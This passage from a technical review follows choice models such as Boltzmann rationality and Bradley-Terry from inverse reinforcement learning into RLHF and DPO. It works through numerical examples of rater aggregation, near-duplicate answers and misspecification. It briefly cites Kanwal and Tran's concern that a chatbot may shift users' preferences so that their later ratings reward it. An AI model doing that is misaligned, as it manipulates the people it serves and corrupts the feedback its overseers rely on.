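By 2020 researchers were applying the formula, under the name Boltzmann rationality, to much more than demonstrations. *Reward-Rational (Implicit) Choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats many kinds of human feedback as a choice from a set of options, each standing for a robot behavior. The person picks an option with probability proportional to exp(β × reward of that behavior). For a demonstration, the set contains every path the person could have shown. For a comparison, it contains two paths, which gives the Bradley-Terry model. When someone switches a robot off, it contains switching the robot off and letting it continue. A robot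 can therefore combine these signals in one estimate of the reward, but the designer has to decide which options the person was choosing from. For example, someone who pushes a robot's arm away from a vase has probably not considered every other possible push.

### Whose error is it?

McFadden's error term represented what the analyst did not know. Rust kept that meaning, since the manager in his model sees the error and takes it into account. In Boltzmann rationality, the error is usually the person's own, and β measures how good they are at getting what they want. Maximum entropy allows a third reading, that people value randomness in their own behavior, though Rawat and Rust see no clear economic reason why anyone would.

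The Boltzmann reading is clearly better for chess, where the reward is known and a move that throws away a won game is a mistake. For most other choices, the two readings fit the same formula to the same data, but the difference between them matters once a machine acts on the estimates. Suppose an assistant now books the bus every day for all the commuters from the first section, for whom the bus had a systematic utility of −2.5 and the car −3. If the errors are slips, commuters choosing for themselves average −2.69, so the assistant gains them 0.19 on average, or 38 cents a trip. If the errors are real advantages that commuters can see, choosing for themselves is worth log(exp(−2.5) + exp(−3)), or −2.03, on average, so the assistant costs them an average of 95 cents a trip.

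Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, object more generally that behavior results from both a reward and a way of pursuing it, and an observer cannot separate the two from behavior alone. For example, reversing the signs of the commuters' two weights and changing β from 1 to −1 leaves every probability the same, but the model now describes people who enjoy delay and expense and tend to choose what they like less. More observations of the same kind cannot rule out this second model. Preferring the simpler explanation does not help either, because reversing the signs makes the model hardly any more complicated.

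One response is to specify the reward in advance. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis by Anderson and colleagues, who could assume that a server wants to win the game. With the reward known, the researchers could infer players' beliefs about their chances from where they served, and they attribute suboptimal serving to distorted beliefs. This works well for tennis but would not help a household robot that has to learn what its owner wants.

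Another approach is to test for rationality before estimating anything. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, uses a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat to test whether purchases at changing prices are consistent with maximizing some utility function. Purchases that imply a cycle of preferences fail the test. The test can reject rationality only because it assumes that utility depends on what people buy and doesn't change between purchases. Someone whose tastes had changed could fail it without making a mistake. Rawat and Rust find relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who are not fully rational.

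### What a wrong model can still recover

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) that even complete knowledge of an agent's optimal behavior does not uniquely determine its reward. One can assign any number h(s) to each state s, then add γh(s′) to the reward for each move from s to s′ and subtract h(s), where γ is the discount factor. Once discounted, these changes cancel along any path except for the h subtracted at the starting state, which no action can affect, so behavior stays the same.

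If h was averaged over the states that actions used to lead to, the terms it added to the reward no longer cancel when the environment changes, and the best actions under the altered reward can differ from those under the true one. Rawat and Rust give the example of a self-driving car that learned its reward from city traffic and then drives in the countryside. They also describe a simulated four-legged robot that learned to walk by imitation and failed completely when researchers disabled two of its legs. A robot whose training separated the reward from these added terms learned to crawl instead. The guarantee behind that method requires each action's outcome to be certain and the reward to depend only on the state. Alternatively, an analyst can observe the same person in two environments, which Cao and colleagues proved determines the reward up to a constant if the environments are different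 enough.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how far real behavior can depart from the assumed model before the inferred reward becomes misleading. Bayesian IRL's formula tolerates some departure because, within any one state, it makes Q* equal to log P(a|s)/β plus a constant. If the fitted reward reproduces the person's choice probabilities, the action they take most often in a state has the highest fitted Q* there. So if people take the best action more often than any other in every state, a machine maximizing the fitted reward will take it too, even if the errors aren't Gumbel and β is wrong. This protects against scattered mistakes, but if most people put off a medical checkup that they would be better off having, the fitted reward will favor putting it off. The argument also covers only which action ranks first in a familiar environment,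 so a machine that has to weigh one reward against another could still go wrong.

### Near-identical robot paths

Bobu and colleagues tested a different weakness, which comes from treating every path as a separate option. A robot arm can pass an obstacle in countless slightly different ways, so the red-bus problem arises whenever one side has more room than the other.

The experiment had 80 participants recruited online, three of whom were excluded for failing an attention check. One group chose between two equally short paths around an obstacle, and 47.5 percent went left. The other group saw the same two paths plus two more on the right, all equally short. If people treated each path as a separate option, the left share should fall to 23 percent. Of the 37 people in this group, 41 percent went left. That differs significantly from 23 percent but not from 47.5 percent, the share expected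 if people treated the three right-hand paths as one. With so few people, the standard error is about 8 percentage points, so the extra paths may still have drawn some people away from the left.

Their correction, called LESS, divides each path's exponential by the density of similar paths around it:

P(path) ∝ exp(R(path)) / Σ similarity(path, path′)

Three nearly identical paths then get the same total weight as one path. Unlike nested logit, this method doesn't require anyone to sort paths into groups, but the designer still has to choose the features that define similarity.

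The correction also changes what a robot infers from a demonstration. Under the Boltzmann model, a demonstrated path with many close neighbors has a low probability whatever the reward, so the robot learns too little from it and too much from a path with few neighbors. In simulations by Bobu and colleagues, LESS and the Boltzmann model each recovered the reward better than the other when the demonstrations came from that same model, so the benefit of LESS depends on which model better describes how people choose.

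Twelve people then guided a real robot arm carrying a coffee mug, for example to keep it away from a laptop. Since nobody can list every possible path, the program compared each demonstration with a random sample of paths, and Bobu and colleagues checked whether different samples led to the same conclusions. In the laptop task, with samples of 10 to 100 paths, LESS gave more consistent results than the Boltzmann model, but with 300 or more the difference was not significant. When they pooled all twelve people's demonstrations, LESS was less consistent. They attribute this to a few demonstrations in sparse regions dominating the Boltzmann estimate, which makes it stable whether or not those demonstrations are representative. They did not know the participants' true rewards, so they could not determine which model's estimates were more accurate.

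## 2017–2026: Human comparisons in language-model training and the disputed assumptions

Few people could write the ideal answer to every question a chatbot might get, but it is easier to pick the better of two answers. Paul Christiano and colleagues built a training method on human comparisons in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), using people's choices between short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. They credited their choice formula to Bradley and Terry and to the choice rule of Luce and the psychologist Roger Shepard, so it came to them from statistics and psychology, not from McFadden's economics. Developers later applied the method to language models under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

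### Fitting a reward model

A rater reads a prompt and two responses, A and B, and picks one. A neural network called the reward model gives each response a score r, and the method assumes that the rater prefers A with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is a two-option conditional logit in which the network's score takes the place of V. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive it as McFadden did, from utilities with independent Gumbel errors. Developers fit the network by maximum likelihood, which means minimizing the sum over all comparisons of

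−log P(chosen over rejected)

If response A scores 1.2 and response B scores 0.7, the predicted probability that the rater picks A is 62 percent, the same as for the bus in the first section. The comparison adds 0.47 to the sum if the rater picks A and 0.97 if the rater picks B. Each training step raises the chosen response's score and lowers the other's, and the changes are larger when the network gave the rater's choice a lower probability.

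Because the network takes a response's text as input, it can score responses that nobody has compared, just as McFadden could calculate V for a route that was only planned. But it has no short list of weights, so an analyst can't divide one weight by another to learn, for example, how much detail raters would give up for a shorter answer.

Developers then train the language model to write responses with high scores. From each score they subtract a penalty, β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the original model. Developers choose this β, unlike the β of Boltzmann rationality, which describes a person.

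### Direct preference optimization

In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which keeps the choice model but drops the separate reward model. The derivation has two steps. First, write π₀(y) for the original model's probability of response y. The model that best trades off reward against the penalty has a known form,

π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is a sum over all possible responses to the prompt, far too many to calculate. Solving for the reward gives

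r(y) = β log[π(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z

The second step puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula. Z is the same for both responses, so it cancels, and the score difference becomes

r(A) − r(B) = β log[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β log[π(B)/π₀(B)]

Every term on the right-hand side comes from the language model and its original version, so developers can minimize the same negative log-likelihood by adjusting the language model directly. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a best-fitting reward function exists, DPO's ideal solution is the model the two-stage method would produce. Any flaw in the choice model therefore affects both methods.

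The last equation also shows how strongly training can amplify a preference. When β is 0.1, a common setting, fitting a 62–38 split among raters requires a score difference of 0.5, which multiplies the odds that the model writes A instead of B by exp(5), or about 148.

### One score for all raters

Both methods give each response one score, regardless of who judges it. Suppose 80 percent of raters favor A by 1 unit of utility and 20 percent favor B by 5. Average utility is higher for B, by 5 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.2. But majority raters pick A 73.1 percent of the time and minority raters pick it 0.7 percent of the time, so A wins 58.6 percent of comparisons. The fitted score is higher for A, by log(0.586/0.414), or 0.35. At β = 0.1, training would make the odds of writing A rather than B about 33 times higher.

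Stronger feelings in the minority would hardly change this. If they favored B by 50 units, A would still win 58.5 percent of comparisons, because a rater can choose B at most 100 percent of the time. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, describe the effect as a reweighting of raters. When utility is linear and the differences between responses are normally distributed, the pooled score reflects an average of raters' tastes, weighted by the variance of each rater's choices, P(1 − P), averaged over pairs. For the single pair here, that variance is 0.20 for a majority rater and 0.007 for a minority rater, who gets almost no weight because their choice is nearly certain.

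The case for B assumes that utilities should be averaged across people. Aouad and colleagues defend this assumption by citing a 1955 theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, but someone who thinks each rater should count once would choose A. The 5 is also hard to interpret, because a rater who picks B 99.3 percent of the time may care a great deal or may have a mild preference and judge very consistently. Adding the 5 to other people's 1s assumes that everyone's errors have the same spread.

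Even on that assumption, the pooled data for this pair would look the same if everybody favored A by 0.35. Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang studied the general problem in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), which Aouad and colleagues cite for the result that no method can recover average utility for every possible population. Gölz and colleagues measure the loss as distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility a training method delivers. The best methods keep this ratio within a constant factor, but for RLHF and DPO it can be unlimited, depending on how developers select the pairs.

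Recovering the average therefore requires an assumption about how people differ. Aouad and colleagues assume that tastes are symmetric around the average, so a taste any distance above it is as common as one the same distance below. The majority in each comparison then prefers the response with the higher average utility. Their sign estimator uses only this fact and picks the scores that agree with the most individual choices. Ordinary training also fits the size of each majority, which reflects disagreement among raters as well as the gap in average utility. This distorts the scores even when tastes are symmetric. Mixed logit with normally distributed tastes, the usual version in economics, satisfies the symmetry assumption.

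The 80–20 population does not meet it. Relative to the average, 80 percent of raters sit 1.2 units toward A and 20 percent sit 4.8 units toward B. The sign estimator would follow the 58.6 percent majority and choose A, as ordinary training does.

Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one response over the other in 43,834 pairs. The researchers fitted a utility function to each simulated person and treated the average as the truth. With 200,000 comparisons, the angle between the estimated and true weights was 63 degrees under ordinary training and 41 degrees with the sign estimator, and the share of pairs ranked wrongly fell from about 12 to 8 percent. The simulated tastes were not symmetric, so the method can help outside the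 conditions of its proof. It also did better than an algorithm that sorted raters into two, three or five groups. But the raters were simulated and the true utilities came from a fitted model, so the test does not show how large the gain would be with real people.

### Letting the strength of preference vary

In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) take the mixed logit approach, citing McFadden and Train. Ordinary DPO multiplies every difference in log probability ratios by the same β. MixDPO treats β as random and averages the predicted probability over its distribution, which is learned along with the language model.

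Imai and colleagues compared the methods on two small open models, using 425 test prompts from each of three datasets. GPT-4 Turbo judged whether each trained model's responses were better than those of a version without preference training. On PRISM, a dataset from more than 1,500 raters with varied values, the larger model won 51.1 percent of the time with DPO, 59.6 percent with a lognormal distribution for β, and 62.3 percent with a gamma distribution. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the lognormal version gained about 2 percentage points on both models, but the gamma version lost 11 points on one and 17 on the other. They conclude that modeling strength preserves overall performance, but the gamma version's losses contradict this.

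Both distributions allow only positive values of β, so raters can differ in how sharply they distinguish good responses from bad ones but must agree on which is which. Imai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. In the 80–20 example, MixDPO could not represent a group that prefers B, and would still favor A. McFadden and Train's theorem doesn't remove the limitation, because it requires random weights on many attributes, and those weights must be able to take either sign. MixDPO has only one random multiplier on one score.

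### Near-identical answers

The Bradley-Terry model also assumes IIA, which is a problem for language because almost any answer can be reworded into a near-duplicate, like the red and blue buses. Xu and colleagues showed how assuming IIA despite such duplicates can reverse a reward model's ranking. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to give a short answer and GPT-4 a more informative one. GPT-4 also simulated the raters, with instructions to look for a concise answer 30 percent of the time and an informative one 70 percent of the time. It chose GPT-4's answers about 70 percent of the time, whether it saw two answers or four.

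When Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on 800 pairs, it predicted about 70 percent of the choices in 1,000 test pairs, roughly the best possible with such raters. They then trained it on 800 lists, each with one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers. Its accuracy on the same test fell below 50 percent, and it tended to score the GPT-3.5 answers higher.

The three GPT-4 answers split 70 percent of the choices, so each gets about 23 percent, while the GPT-3.5 answer gets 30. A logit fitted to these shares scores the GPT-3.5 answer higher than each GPT-4 answer by log(30/23.3), or 0.25. When the same raters compare one GPT-4 answer with the GPT-3.5 answer, a logit fitted to their choices scores the GPT-4 answer higher by log(70/30), or 0.85.

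Training on pairs mostly hides the problem because there is no third answer to split the vote. It appears when people choose from longer lists, for example when software suggests several replies to a customer-service worker and records which one the worker sends. It can get worse as the language model improves, because a good model fills the list with versions of the popular answer. Xu and colleagues prove this for a population with two groups, each preferring one kind of answer and indifferent among answers of that kind. By their formula, if the model writes the popular kind 80 percent of the time and each list has four answers, training on enough data drives the model toward the unpopular kind whenever fewer than 66 percent of people prefer the popular one.

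They suggest turning a choice from a list into several pairwise choices, but warn that this may have its own flaws. The most obvious conversion, which records the chosen answer as beating each of the others, would fail in their experiment. Out of 100 lists, the 70 where raters chose a GPT-4 answer yield 70 pairs in which GPT-4 beats GPT-3.5, but the 30 where they chose a GPT-3.5 answer yield 90 pairs in which GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4. If raters instead rank all four answers, and each group puts all of its preferred model's answers first, 70% of the pairs comparing the two models favor GPT-4, as they should.

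Comparing responses in pairs does not always avoid the problem either. Some training methods score a response by the language model's probability of writing it, without dividing by the original model's probability as DPO does. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer one idea, which has 10 possible wordings, and 40 percent prefer another, which has 100. To fit the pairwise choices, each wording of the first idea must be 1.5 times as probable as each wording of the second. The model then expresses the first idea only 13 percent of the time (15/115). Xu and colleagues expect such methods to favor long answers, because a long answer can usually be worded in more ways.

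### Learning the shape of the curve

Averaging over a random β, as MixDPO does, replaces the logistic curve with another increasing curve. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, goes further and leaves the curve open. He assumes only that

P(A over B) = Φ(r(A) − r(B))

where Φ is some unknown cumulative distribution function. He draws on methods that econometricians developed for binary choices in the 1980s and 1990s.

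Like DPO, his approach calculates the score difference from the language model's probabilities. One version then finds the non-decreasing curve that best fits the raters' choices, adjusts the language model with the curve held fixed, and repeats. Another estimates the curve by averaging the choices made at similar score differences. A third avoids the curve by ranking the comparisons, so that response A should win more often where its estimated lead is larger.

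As in the logit, choices do not reveal the scale of the rewards, so Kallus fixes in advance how far the trained model may move from the original. Under his conditions, having at least three sufficiently varied responses keeps the method from distorting the rewards to fit a wrong curve. This is because A's reward lead over C must equal its lead over B plus B's lead over C, and only stretching every lead by the same factor preserves such sums.

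Instead of assuming a logistic curve, Kallus assumes that everyone shares one average reward, that the errors have the same distribution for every pair, and that the language model is flexible enough to represent the ideal solution. The second assumption would fail if raters were more erratic on long answers than on short ones. His method doesn't address the 80–20 problem either, since any valid curve gives the higher score to the response that wins most often.

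His experiments mix two logistic curves shifted in opposite directions, as if half the raters leaned toward the first response and half toward the second. At the largest shift in his synthetic test, a response better by 0.5 wins about 51 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent without a shift. DPO did as well as the new methods when the curve was logistic, but worse as the shift grew. A small test on the language model Qwen3, with simulated preferences and four repetitions, showed a similar but noisier pattern. Neither test measured how far human raters' choices depart from a logistic curve, which determines how much this matters for them. Thurstone's normal curve usually fits about as well as the logistic, which suggests that moderate departures do little harm.

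### Preferences as the target

All these repairs try to recover what raters prefer. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) dispute that developers should align AI with preferences at all. They object that a utility function may leave no room for values that people cannot measure against each other. A rater choosing between a kind answer and a frank one may pick each half the time, and the Bradley-Terry model would then score them as equally good. A slight improvement to the frank answer should lead the rater to choose it if the two really were equal, but may not if the rater cannot compare kindness with frankness.

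They also argue that a rational person need not maximize expected utility, and that expected utility theory provides no standard for judging which preferences are acceptable. A reward model fits a rater's preference for flattery as readily as a preference for accuracy. They propose instead that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles, such as general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in a system negotiate those standards.

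*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) adds that current training methods treat preferences as uniform and static. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran raise the related objection that people partly form their preferences through interaction, including with AI systems that adapt to them. If a chatbot changes what its users like, their later ratings may reward it for the change.

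Economists working on revealed preference in 2026 have mostly kept preferences as the standard. In *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, Suleymanov (2026) asks whether AI agents carry out the preferences of the people who delegate choices to them. This test is sensible for an agent that buys someone's groceries, but it fits less well when a chatbot answers medical questions from the public, because patients may prefer a reassuring answer to a correct one. McFadden's parking example is a milder case of the same problem. But negotiated standards do not resolve the 80–20 example, because people will disagree about the standards too, and someone will have to decide how much a minority's strong objection should count.

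Researchers have also used choice models to study language models themselves. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues fit a choice model to a language model's decisions to estimate what the language model treats as undesirable. In July 2026, Buchanan and Foster reported in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that twelve language models ranked investments consistently but violated IIA, because adding a clearly inferior third investment could change how strongly a model preferred one of the other two.
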